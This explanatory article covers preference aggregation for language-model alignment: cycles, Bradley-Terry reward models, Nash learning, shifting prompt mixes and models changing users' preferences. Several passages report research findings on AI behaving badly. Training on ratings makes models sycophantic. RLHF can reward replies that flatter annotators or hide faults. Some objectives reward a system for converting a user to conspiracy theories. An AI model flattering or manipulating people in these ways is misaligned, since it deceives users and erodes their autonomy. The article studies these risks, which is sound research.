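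The fitted scores always rank replies by their average win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda score. This can contradict the majority even without a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people prefer A, B and C in that order, and three people prefer C, A and B in that order. A 60% majority prefers C to either alternative. But everyone prefers A to B, so A's average win rate is 70% and C's is 60%, and Bradley-Terry ranks A first. That is not obviously a mistake, since nobody ranks A last and two of the five rank C last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability, and its critics complain that this rewards bland options.

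### When a score can represent majorities

Bradley-Terry is only one way to assign scores. In a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, Liu and colleagues ask whether any other way would do better. They require only that the reply a majority prefers in each pair has the higher score. They prove that if no pair is tied, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. No scores can represent a cycle, but without ties or cycles the majority preferences form a ranking, which scores can always represent.

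Checking the replies three at a time is enough to detect a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three for the same reason.

With only three replies, cycles are fairly rare. Liu and colleagues simulated random ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings, and about 6% of them produced a cycle. But 20 replies contain 1,140 different groups of three. If at least three annotators each rank $n$ replies at random, Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of a cycle is at least

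$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so it approaches one as the replies multiply.

The case of three annotators shows why. If every ranking is equally likely, their majorities on any three replies form a cycle with probability 1/18. Suppose we divide the $n$ replies into separate groups of three. The groups are independent, so the chance that none of them contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{n/3}$, which is 56% for 30 replies and 0.3% for 300. The true chance of avoiding a cycle is lower, because a cycle can also combine replies from different groups.

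Another version of the theorem allows some replies to be better than others by giving each reply $i$ a positive weight $\lambda_i$. In this model, each annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining replies in the same way, and so on down to the last. The probability of a cycle still approaches one if the weights stay between fixed limits.

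### Do the assumptions describe real replies?

Liu and colleagues' theorem supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that reward models will almost certainly fail to capture human preferences. In their model, the odds that a randomly chosen person prefers reply $i$ to reply $j$ are $\lambda_i$ to $\lambda_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log \lambda_i$ as the score. The population the annotators come from therefore fits Bradley-Terry exactly, and its majorities contain no cycles. Cycles appear in the annotators' majorities because a small panel sometimes disagrees with the population by chance, and with enough replies these disagreements are bound to form a cycle.

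Suppose three replies, A, B and C, have weights of 4, 2 and 1. In the population, 67% prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C and 80% prefer A to C. A panel of three people will occasionally produce a cycle, but a panel of a thousand almost never will. The cycle over the lease persists however many people take part, because it comes from groups who want different things. The theorem leaves out such groups because it assumes that everyone's ranking comes from the same random process.

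The other assumptions also don't match practice well. The theorem fixes the number of annotators while the number of replies each one ranks keeps growing, but annotators usually see only a few replies, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires strict rankings. A language model can write hundreds of paraphrases of one answer, and few people would prefer one paraphrase to another. Forcing annotators to rank them would produce cycles that hardly matter. The limits on the weights are harmless for a fixed set of replies, but if some replies are vastly better than others, a cycle may become likely only in an enormous collection.

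A cycle among three terrible replies doesn't matter much either, since no developer wants the model to give any of them. Liu and colleagues also show that, in the same model, the chance that one reply beats every other by a majority falls towards zero as the number of replies, $n$, grows. With three annotators, it falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This result also assumes random rankings from a single population and a panel of fixed size. Only data can show whether real majorities form cycles often enough to matter.

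### Training as a game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that does not need the majorities to be transitive. It starts with a preference model that, given a prompt and two replies, estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because the model estimates this separately for each pair, it can represent a cycle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits an earlier paper by Wang and colleagues with first studying this kind of learning problem.

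For two language models $\pi$ and $\pi'$, let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that a person prefers a reply from $\pi$ to a reply from $\pi'$, averaged over prompts from $\mathcal{D}$. The aim is to find

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which means choosing the model that does best against its toughest opponent. The game is symmetric, so the best that any model can guarantee is 50%. A model that achieves this is a Nash equilibrium strategy, and no opponent can win more than half of its comparisons with it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists, provided that models can choose their replies at random.

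Suppose there are three possible replies. People prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. A model that always gives one reply loses to a model that always gives the reply that beats it, so the equilibrium must be a mixture. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of the three replies. Each reply must win exactly half of its comparisons with the mixture. Subtracting one half from every win rate gives

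$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & 0.4b - 0.1c = 0 \\
\text{B:}\quad & 0.1c - 0.4a = 0 \\
\text{C:}\quad & 0.1a - 0.1b = 0
\end{aligned}$$

The third line gives $a = b$ and the first gives $c = 4b$. Since the probabilities add up to one, the model should give A and B one time in six each, and C two times in three.

C gets the highest probability even though A has the best average record. A wins 65% of its comparisons with the other two, while C wins 50% and B wins 35%. In a three-reply cycle, each reply's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, and the widest margin here is A's over B. C beats A, and only B beats C, but an opponent who uses B to beat C loses heavily whenever the model gives A.

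The best Bradley-Terry fit to the same comparisons gives A, C and B scores of about 0.42, 0 and −0.42.

| Comparison | Actual preference | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The fit matches every average win rate but gets two of the three majorities wrong. With a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, training on these scores would produce a model that nearly always gives A, even though most people prefer C to A.

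Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is tied, the equilibrium is a single reply rather than a mixture exactly when that reply beats every other by a majority. The other replies may still form a cycle. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly, the winner is also the reply with the highest score, so both methods choose it. Munos and colleagues show that the methods can still disagree when a penalty or other constraint limits the model's choices, because the choice with the highest average score does not always win the most comparisons.

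### How training finds the equilibrium

A real prompt has far too many possible replies for anyone to solve the equations directly, so training approaches the equilibrium in small steps. Munos and colleagues call their procedure Nash-MD. In its exact form, it works as follows:

1. Blend the current model $\pi_t$ with the starting model $\pi_0$ by taking a weighted geometric average of their probabilities. Call the result $\bar\pi_t$.
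2. Find how often each reply $y$ would beat a reply from this blend.
3. Set the new probabilities so that $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)}$, where $\eta$ controls the size of the step.
4. Repeat with the new model.

The blend prevents a common problem in games of this kind, where the model can keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it. A model that mostly gives A loses to C, so training makes C more likely, but C then loses to B, which loses to A. The average of all the model's versions may still converge, but storing many copies of a large language model takes a lot of storage space. Munos and colleagues prove that under Nash-MD the latest version converges without averaging. It converges to the equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which each player is penalized for moving away from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. After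 $T$ steps, the remaining distance is at most proportional to $1/T$.

A language model can't compute the win rate of every possible reply, so the practical version uses samples. It draws one reply from the current model and one from an approximation of the blend, compares them using the preference model, and adjusts the current model based on the result. Munos and colleagues tried this on text summaries to demonstrate the method, not to show that it beats ordinary RLHF.

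*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the game to one model playing against itself. The model produces several attempts, a person or a preference model compares them in pairs, and each attempt's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. One player is enough because two identical copies that learn by the same rule from the same comparisons would stay identical. The theoretical guarantee covers the average of the versions of the model produced during training rather than the last one.

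The reward for a reply therefore changes as the model changes. Suppose a model gives the three replies in the 90-60-60 game equally often. A then wins 60% of its comparisons with the model's own replies, C wins 50% and B wins 40%, so training makes the model give A more often. By the time the model gives A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, C has the highest win rate, at 55% to A's 51%.

Swamy and colleagues tested their method on three groups whose transitive rankings of three options combined into a cycle. The method found almost exactly the right mixture of options, while training with a reward model typically settled on a single one. They also tested it on simulated robots, but not on language models. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) used a related method to train a language model on cyclic preferences over three colours, and the model gave each colour about a third of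 the time.

### Representing cycles with vectors

A preference model that reads both replies together has practical drawbacks. Comparing every pair among 100 replies takes 4,950 readings, and the verdict can depend on which reply comes first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, the paper that begins from a general function of two replies, describes a cheaper design that reads each reply once and turns it into a vector, or list of numbers. In the simplest case, each vector has two numbers, and the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$ are

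$$s(y, y') = v_1 v'_2 - v_2 v'_1 = |v|\,|v'| \sin\theta$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are the two vectors and $\theta$ is the anticlockwise angle from $v$ to $v'$. Swapping the replies only reverses the sign, so their order makes no difference.

This formula can represent the cycle over the lease. The vectors for A, B and C can be three arrows of equal length from the same point, each 120 degrees anticlockwise from the one before. The turn from C back to A is also 120 degrees, so each reply beats the next by the same amount. If the arrows are about 0.89 units long, the log-odds are 0.69, which gives the two-thirds majorities.

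Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every reply has the vector $(r(y), 1)$, so the formula reduces to $r(y) - r(y')$. With longer vectors, the formula adds up several two-number terms, and with enough of them it can reproduce any table of pairwise preferences.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify a weakness in this design. Suppose a fourth reply, D, is better than all three in the cycle. With two-number vectors, a reply beats only the replies that lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. The replies in a cycle point all around the centre, so D cannot beat them all. Longer vectors can handle some of these cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed length is enough for every cycle.

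Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score:

$$s(y, y') = r(y) - r(y') + c(y, y')$$

where $c(y, y')$ is the cyclic part, calculated from vectors as before. If D's score is 2 and the others score 0, D starts with log-odds of 2 against each of them. With arrows 0.89 units long, the cyclic part can change this by at most 0.8, so people should still prefer D at least 77% of the time.

The 90-60-60 game combines the two parts. Its scores are 0.60 for A, 0 for C and −0.60 for B, and the remainder that these scores don't explain is a cycle of equal strength on all three pairs.

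| Comparison | Log-odds | From the scores | From the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |

The scores favour A over C and C over B, but the cycle is strong enough to reverse both preferences.

Huang and colleagues also use the split during training. They give the scores extra weight at first and phase in the cyclic part, so that the language model learns broad differences in quality before the cycles. On a standard test of preference models, the hybrid improved accuracy by about one percentage point. In practice, the two parts do not separate cleanly. The theory requires the vectors to average zero, but in one trained model the average was (0.13, −0.51). The vectors had probably encoded some of the ranking, so the size of the cyclic part is not a reliable measure of how cyclic people's preferences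 are.

### Objections and answers

One complaint is that the equilibrium chooses replies at random. In the 90-60-60 game, one user in six receives B, although 90% of people prefer A to B. Someone who sends the same prompt twice may get two different replies, which is fine if they asked for a poem but worrying if they asked about a drug dose.

Munos and colleagues answer that a mixture reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a single reply does, and is more stable. Suppose lawyers grow from a third of the population to 34%, while landlords and tenants fall to 33% each. A model that maximises the Bradley-Terry score would always give A. If landlords were the slightly larger group instead, it would always give B. The equilibrium barely changes in either case. With 34% lawyers, it gives A and C 34% of the time each and B 32%.

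This is a good argument when there is a cycle, but it does not show that Nash learning protects minorities in general. If 51% of people prefer A to every other reply, the equilibrium gives A every time and ignores the other 49%. Even with a cycle, a model that could tell lawyers, landlords and tenants apart would do better than a lottery. In the evenly divided population, it could give everyone their first choice, while the lottery gives each person their first, second and third choices equally often.

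The equilibrium also depends on which replies are available. Without B in the 90-60-60 game, it would give C every time instead of two-thirds of the time, even though preferences between A and C haven't changed. Bradley-Terry scores are at least as sensitive to the available replies. They put A above C when B is present, because A beats B so easily, but C above A when B is absent. Near-copies of B in the data would raise A's score further. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which write many versions of the same answer. In the game, exact copies of B would only split B's one-sixth probability among themselves.

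*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt that rules of this kind, called maximal lotteries, are the only probabilistic voting rules that satisfy the economist Kenneth Arrow's axioms. One of these axioms says that a group's preference between two options should not depend on other options. Removing B changes how often the model gives each reply, but it does not violate this axiom, because people still prefer C to A by 60 to 40.

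A more serious limitation is that win rates don't measure absolute quality. A model at equilibrium wins half of its comparisons with itself whether its replies are excellent or merely the best of a bad set. Bradley-Terry scores don't solve this problem, because they have no zero point. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning offers optimal guarantees about how well off people will be, among methods that use only comparisons. These guarantees limit how much worse the result can be than the best available one, but they don't establish that the best available one is good.

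Developers could track progress by comparing each new version with a fixed reference model, but cycles can make this misleading. In the 90-60-60 game, a model that always gives A beats a reference that always gives B 90% of the time. A model that always gives C beats the same reference only 40% of the time, yet most people prefer C to A.

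## Prompts and preferences that change with the model

Reward models and preference games handle cyclic preferences differently, but both treat the prompts and people's preferences as fixed. Yet a better model attracts new requests, and people who talk to it every day may come to want different things. On one view, the model therefore partly shapes both the prompts it receives and the preferences it is meant to satisfy. The defence of treating them as fixed is that this is accurate enough for one round of training, as long as developers update the prompts and preferences often.

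### What people ask for

The mix of requests changes quickly. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted conversations with OpenAI's chatbot by topic and purpose. TechSpot reports from their paper that the non-work share of use, excluding enterprise accounts, rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Most of the change came from existing users asking for different things. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, requests for information grew from 14% to 24% of messages by June 2025, while writing fell from 36% to 24%.

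The trend appears in several countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title, finds that personal conversations make up 55% to 64% of the total in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and that the share has risen steadily in all four. In Australia, writing accounted for 54% of conversations in November 2023, but use later broadened towards reflective and personal topics, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026).

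The mix of requests to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, also changes. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations in the Claude app and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, although Anthropic (2026) attributes part of the fall to winter holidays. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic over the same three months. The mix also varies by day and hour. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. People most often asked for sleep advice at around 5 a.m. and for recipes at around 6 p.m.

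Showing that better models cause these changes is harder. In an earlier report, Anthropic noted that usage had changed alongside improved models, new features and a broader customer base, whose effects are difficult to separate. New features do seem to affect usage. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) finds that people treated ChatGPT as a companion in about 35% of turns in voice conversations, compared with 14% elsewhere, and suggests that voice made such use feel more natural. But people who wanted company may also have been more likely to choose voice.

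Some apparent shifts in prompts only reflect users moving between products. Programmers increasingly use Claude through Claude Code, a separate coding tool, so a falling share of coding in the chat app doesn't necessarily mean they ask for less code. OpenAI excludes enterprise accounts and its coding tool, Codex, from its published usage figures, and warns that the figures probably understate business and technical use. A developer who wants to sample the real prompt distribution first has to decide which products to include.

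### A verdict that reverses

A change in the mix can reverse a comparison between two models even if neither model changes and nobody's preferences do. Suppose a new model wins 60% of comparisons with the old one on coding and 35% on personal advice. If coding makes up a share $c$ of use and advice the rest, the new model's overall win rate is

$$0.60c + 0.35(1 - c) = 0.35 + 0.25c$$

| Coding's share of use | New model's overall win rate |
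|---|---|
| 70% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 40% | 45% |

The new model is better when coding exceeds 60% of use and worse when coding is below 60%. If the same two win rates applied to all non-personal and all personal prompts respectively, the new model would win about 51% of comparisons on weekdays and 48% at weekends, so Anthropic's weekly usage cycle would be enough to change which model wins more often.

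Reporting the two win rates separately avoids the reversal, but the developer still has to decide how to weigh a loss on advice against a gain on coding.

The problem is worse if the mix of prompts depends on which model is in service. Suppose coding is 40% of use with the old model but would rise to 70% with the new one, because the new model would attract programmers and drive away people seeking advice. On today's prompts, the new model wins only 45% of comparisons, so the developer keeps the old one. If the developer had released the new model, it would have won 52.5% of comparisons on the resulting prompts. Each model wins on the prompts it attracts, so newer data would only confirm whichever choice the developer had made. Data collected after a release would also omit people who had left because the advice got worse.

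### The prompts that developers label

Developers can train only on prompts they have labels for. These differ from the prompts users later send, partly because of the delay but more because of how developers collect them. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries contributed to PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI replies. They wrote their own prompts. However, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instructions for some conversations asked them to discuss their values or a controversial subject, and few people have such instructions in mind when they open a chatbot.

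Reweighting can correct a set of labelled prompts if only its proportions are wrong. Suppose questions about medicines make up 2% of 10,000 labelled prompts but 20% of real use. Giving each of those 200 prompts ten times its original weight, and slightly reducing the weight of the others, restores the right mix. But this adds no information about medicines, so a fifth of the total weight now falls on only 200 prompts. Reweighting also can't correct for kinds of request that are missing from the labelled set.

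In *Beyond RLHF*, the replies that annotators judge can also come from a different model than the target model, the one training aims at. The paper measures this mismatch with a coverage coefficient, the smallest number $C$ such that any candidate model's average squared error in scoring the target model's replies is at most $C$ times its average squared error in scoring the labelled ones. In the paper's guarantee for its simplest method, the error is proportional to $C/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so a coefficient ten times as large requires ten times as many comparisons to guarantee the same error. Both averages use the same prompt distribution, so the coefficient doesn't account for a change in the prompts.

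### Conversations

In a conversation, the prompts depend on the model directly. The prompt for the second reply consists of the user's first message $x_1$, the model's answer $y_1$ and the user's response $u_2$. If $h$ is the probability of each response, the probability of a particular second prompt is

$$P_\pi(x_1, y_1, u_2) = \mathcal{D}(x_1)\,\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)\,h(u_2 \mid x_1, y_1)$$

The middle factor is the model itself, so training changes the distribution of second prompts even if users still open conversations and respond to the model in the same way.

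Judging each reply separately can then reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose someone asks for help with a letter to a landlord. A model could write a draft at once and then revise it, and the user would score each version 6 out of 10. Or it could first ask what the dispute is about, which the user would score 4, and then write a draft that scores 9. The second conversation has the higher total, 13 points to 12, but an annotator who sees only the first replies would prefer the immediate draft.

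One solution is to treat the opening message as the only prompt and rank whole conversations instead of replies. The prompt distribution then stays the same, provided the model does not affect how people open conversations. But every conversation now needs a user, and real users are expensive. Simulated users are poor substitutes. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play their participants and talk to the same four models. It picked the participant's favourite 32% of the time, when chance would give 25%. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users also raised different and less varied subjects, so training on their conversations would introduce a new mismatch in the prompts.

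Data from real conversations also depend on the models that took part. In PRISM, participants rated opening replies from up to four models, and only the highest-rated model continued the conversation. Later prompts therefore mostly follow replies that people liked, so they provide little training in recovering from a bad answer.

However, the first reply may be informative enough for choosing between models. In 2025, 530 PRISM participants returned to compare four models: a generic model, one that received a description of the participant in its instructions, one trained further on everyone's 2023 ratings, and one trained on the same ratings but also tailored to each participant. Participants preferred the first reply of the tailored model in 32% of trials, the one trained on everyone's ratings in 28%, the generic one in 22% and the one with a description in 18%. The order was the same after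 a conversation of about five turns. Longer conversations would be a harder test because early mistakes have more time to matter.

### Preferences that a model can influence

A better sample of prompts would not help if the model also changed what people prefer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this possibility by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. In the standard version, a system in state $s_t$ takes action $a_t$, moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and earns a reward. Carroll and colleagues add a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ depends on $\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$:

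$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The same action can now have several scores, one for each cognitive state, and somebody has to decide which of them counts.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores exposure at −100, but once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100. The initial Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he later comes to like it, while the converted Bob wants the system always to show it. No behaviour is best by both standards, which the paper calls normative ambiguity.

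We cannot tell from the formal structure which Bob is right. The numbers would be the same if the example used piano practice instead of conspiracy theories. A child may hate practicing at first and later love it, and many parents would encourage that change.

### Whose preferences to serve: earlier, current or later

An obvious answer is to score each action by the preferences the person has at the time:

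$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps over which the system plans. If doing nothing scores zero, ten exposures give a total of $-100 + 9 \times 100 = 800$, so the best plan is to convert Bob immediately. The total from converting him is zero after two steps and positive from the third. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

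Scoring everything by the person's final preferences rewards influence even sooner, because Bob's initial objection never counts. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to this objective, since annotators judge a reply after reading it. A reply that flatters annotators, sounds authoritative or hides its faults may get a better judgment than they would have given it beforehand.

The alternative is to keep optimizing for the person's initial preferences. This protects the original Bob, but it would also hold back someone who was about to change for the better. If a therapy chatbot learns its objective from a patient who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may go on encouraging patterns the patient might otherwise have begun to question. A system that optimizes for initial preferences can also still influence the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher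 Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system optimizing for that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though his new self would score every step at −10.

They consider five further objectives, and each has a weakness.

| Preferences to serve | Aim | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person would have developed without the system | Allow natural change | Gives up on helping people improve beyond their natural course, and can still reward influence |
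| Current ones, as long as the system leaves their natural course unchanged | Rule out influence | May leave the system with almost nothing it can do |
| Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Remove the incentive to plan influence | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays immediately |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Avoid following bad changes | Someone must choose the set, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
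| Every set the person could come to have, with none served worse than if the system did nothing | Allow only influence that is clearly good | Often permits only inaction, as in Bob's case |

Changing how far ahead a system plans does not solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, but it does have a reason to show people clickbait, which gets a click now and loses their trust later. A system that looks further ahead accounts for the lost trust, but it also has time to benefit from converting Bob.

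These examples show the best plan under each objective, but they don't show what training would produce. Carroll and colleagues chose simple cases to prove that each objective can fail, so the cases give little evidence of how often it would. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count when someone changes.

### Does talking to a model change people?

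Models can shift people's judgments when developers tell them to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as promoting an underperforming relative, on a scale from 1 to 9. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. For 26 of the participants, the chatbot also argued for strictness on some acts, and the average rating of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed after conversations with a second chatbot about other subjects. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

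The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which weakens the design because extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people are asked again. The ratings in the control condition started near the middle, so they had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule out drift as the explanation, but choosing the direction of each push at random would have been more convincing.

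Models in ordinary use aren't told to persuade, so the neutral case matters more for alignment. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 Americans advise people facing three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city or stay where a partner was happy. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each dilemma. Before advising on the second, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told not to recommend anything or advocate any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

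On a six-point scale, people who had a conversation shifted towards personal goals, relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers did. The change came mainly from values such as achievement, and its direction was much the same for all three models. By the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the difference had disappeared. Conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading, so some of the effect may have come from thinking about the dilemma for longer. Even a temporary shift could matter for training, because annotators often judge a conversation as soon as it ends.

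Longer exposure can change whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The proportion who would choose AI for discussing personal matters changed as follows.

| Assigned subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
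| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% across the whole trial. The group with non-personal subjects hardly changed, so the passage of time and general familiarity with ChatGPT are unlikely to explain the drop.

But this may be learning rather than influence. In Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments, people who spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to an AI found it more supportive than they had expected. Similarly, someone who tries a restaurant and goes back has learned about the restaurant, but their tastes may not have changed. Carroll and colleagues' $\theta$ includes beliefs as well as preferences, so their definition of influence covers both cases, although most people would object to only some of the changes it includes. Whatever the cause, people who act on the new preference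 will send more personal prompts, which changes the prompt distribution.

These experiments measured moral judgments, general values and choices of whom to talk to. None measured whether someone would choose a different reply from the same pair after months of using a model, which is what RLHF depends on.

### What a new snapshot can fix

Liu and colleagues note that training prompts can come from a fixed database or from a collection that developers update in response to earlier replies. Frequent updates handle changes that would have happened without the model well, such as more tax questions in April or a new programming language.

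Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that preferences may not need updating often. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of returning participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet 92% agreed that their 2023 description of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Only one theme, a wish for personalised guidance, became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50%. The two models trained on the old ratings also beat the generic model, including in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a subject the original study had not assigned.

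This is good evidence that a two-year-old snapshot can still be useful, but the 92% probably overstates how stable preferences are. Agreeing with one's own earlier statement is easier than writing the same one again, and people can keep a general wish for accuracy or politeness while their views of which replies are accurate or polite change a lot. People's answers also vary over time without any influence from a model, so a change in their answers would not by itself show that the model caused it.

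Updates are least useful when the model has caused the change. If a system has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, new labels will show that he wants more conspiracy theories, and retraining on them will entrench the change. Research suggests how something milder might happen with chatbots. Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's ratings made models more sycophantic (readier to agree and flatter) and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and that participants rated conversations with these traits more highly. In Shi and colleagues' trial, people whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to prefer AI for personal matters afterwards, even after adjusting for their initial preference. Nobody has yet followed the same people through several rounds of training to see whether the two effects reinforce each other.

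Detecting such a loop would require comparing people's preferences with what they would have preferred without the model, which is how Carroll and colleagues define influence. The obvious way to estimate the latter is to survey people who don't use AI, but they are becoming hard to find. Among Kirk and colleagues' participants, the share who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% in 2023 to 2.1% in 2025.

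## The case against a ranking as the target

Collecting fresh labels every week from people no model had influenced would still give a developer only a ranking of replies. Some researchers argue that a ranking is the wrong target even when people's preferences are perfectly consistent. It doesn't show how much better one reply is than another, why people prefer that reply, or whether their preference should decide how the model responds.

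### Rankings without strengths

Suppose users send only two prompts, one asking for a wedding speech and one for a spreadsheet formula, and send them equally often. Model F writes a slightly better speech. Model G writes a formula that works, while F's gives wrong totals. Each model wins on one prompt, so each wins half of all comparisons. An accounting firm would want G, but a wedding planner who cares little about spreadsheets might want F, even though they agree about which speech and which formula is better.

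| | Wedding speech | Spreadsheet formula | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm's scores | F ahead by 1 | G ahead by 20 | G ahead by 9.5 |
| Wedding planner's scores | F ahead by 20 | G ahead by 1 | F ahead by 9.5 |

The firm and the planner would give a training algorithm identical rankings, so it would choose the same model for both, and that model would be wrong for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use this kind of example to prove that no algorithm can select the best available model for every possible set of preferences if it learns only from ordinal data, which record which of two replies is better. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the firm and the planner would agree on those too.

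A developer has to choose between whole models, not between replies to one prompt. Whitfill and Slocum therefore start from the developer's preferences over models. They assume that these preferences are complete and transitive, that they don't jump when probabilities change slightly, and that mixing the same third model into both options doesn't change which one the developer prefers. Some score $r$ then exists for which better models always have higher totals:

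$$V(\pi) = \sum_{x} \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

Here $r(x, y)$ reflects both how common the prompt is and how much the reply matters. A second score $r'$ represents the same preferences over models exactly when

$$r'(x, y) = a\, r(x, y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

Each prompt can have its own zero point, $b(x)$, but all prompts must share the same unit, $a$. Separate rankings for each prompt don't provide a shared unit. For example, multiplying the accounting firm's scores for speeches by 30 would leave both of its rankings unchanged but switch its choice from G to F.

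Rankings would be enough if one available model gave the best reply to every prompt, but in practice training involves trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked a model's fit to 100 test comparisons while they trained it by direct preference optimisation. The fit improved on average but got worse on 27 of the comparisons.

### Inferring strength from choices

Defenders of ordinary RLHF can answer that Bradley-Terry already infers how strongly people prefer a reply from how often they choose it. The impossibility result assumes comparisons without random error. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that, with many noisy comparisons of each pair from one person, a Bradley-Terry fit would recover that person's scores apart from the zero point.

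Typical datasets contain only one comparison per pair, so they fall far short of this. How often people choose a reply can also be a poor guide to how much the choice matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone would pick the corrected reply in both cases, so Bradley-Terry would treat the two corrections as about equally important.

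Pooling answers from people who disagree makes matters worse. Suppose 60% of users score reply A 3 points above reply B, and the other 40% score B 9 points above A. B is better on average by $0.4 \times 9 - 0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ points. If each user follows the Bradley-Terry model, the larger group picks A 95% of the time and the smaller group picks B 99.99% of the time. A wins 57% of comparisons overall, so training would favour A. The smaller group's preference is three times as strong, but this barely changes its choices, because a 3-point gap would already lead it to pick B 95% of the time.

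Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss as "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. They give each reply a utility between 0 and 1 for each user. If the log-odds of choosing a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 are 10, and each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about 5. For some populations, it therefore delivers about a fifth or less of the best achievable average. Nash learning comes close to this minimum distortion. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with those log-odds when training limits how far the model may move from its starting point.

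### Asking for the strength directly

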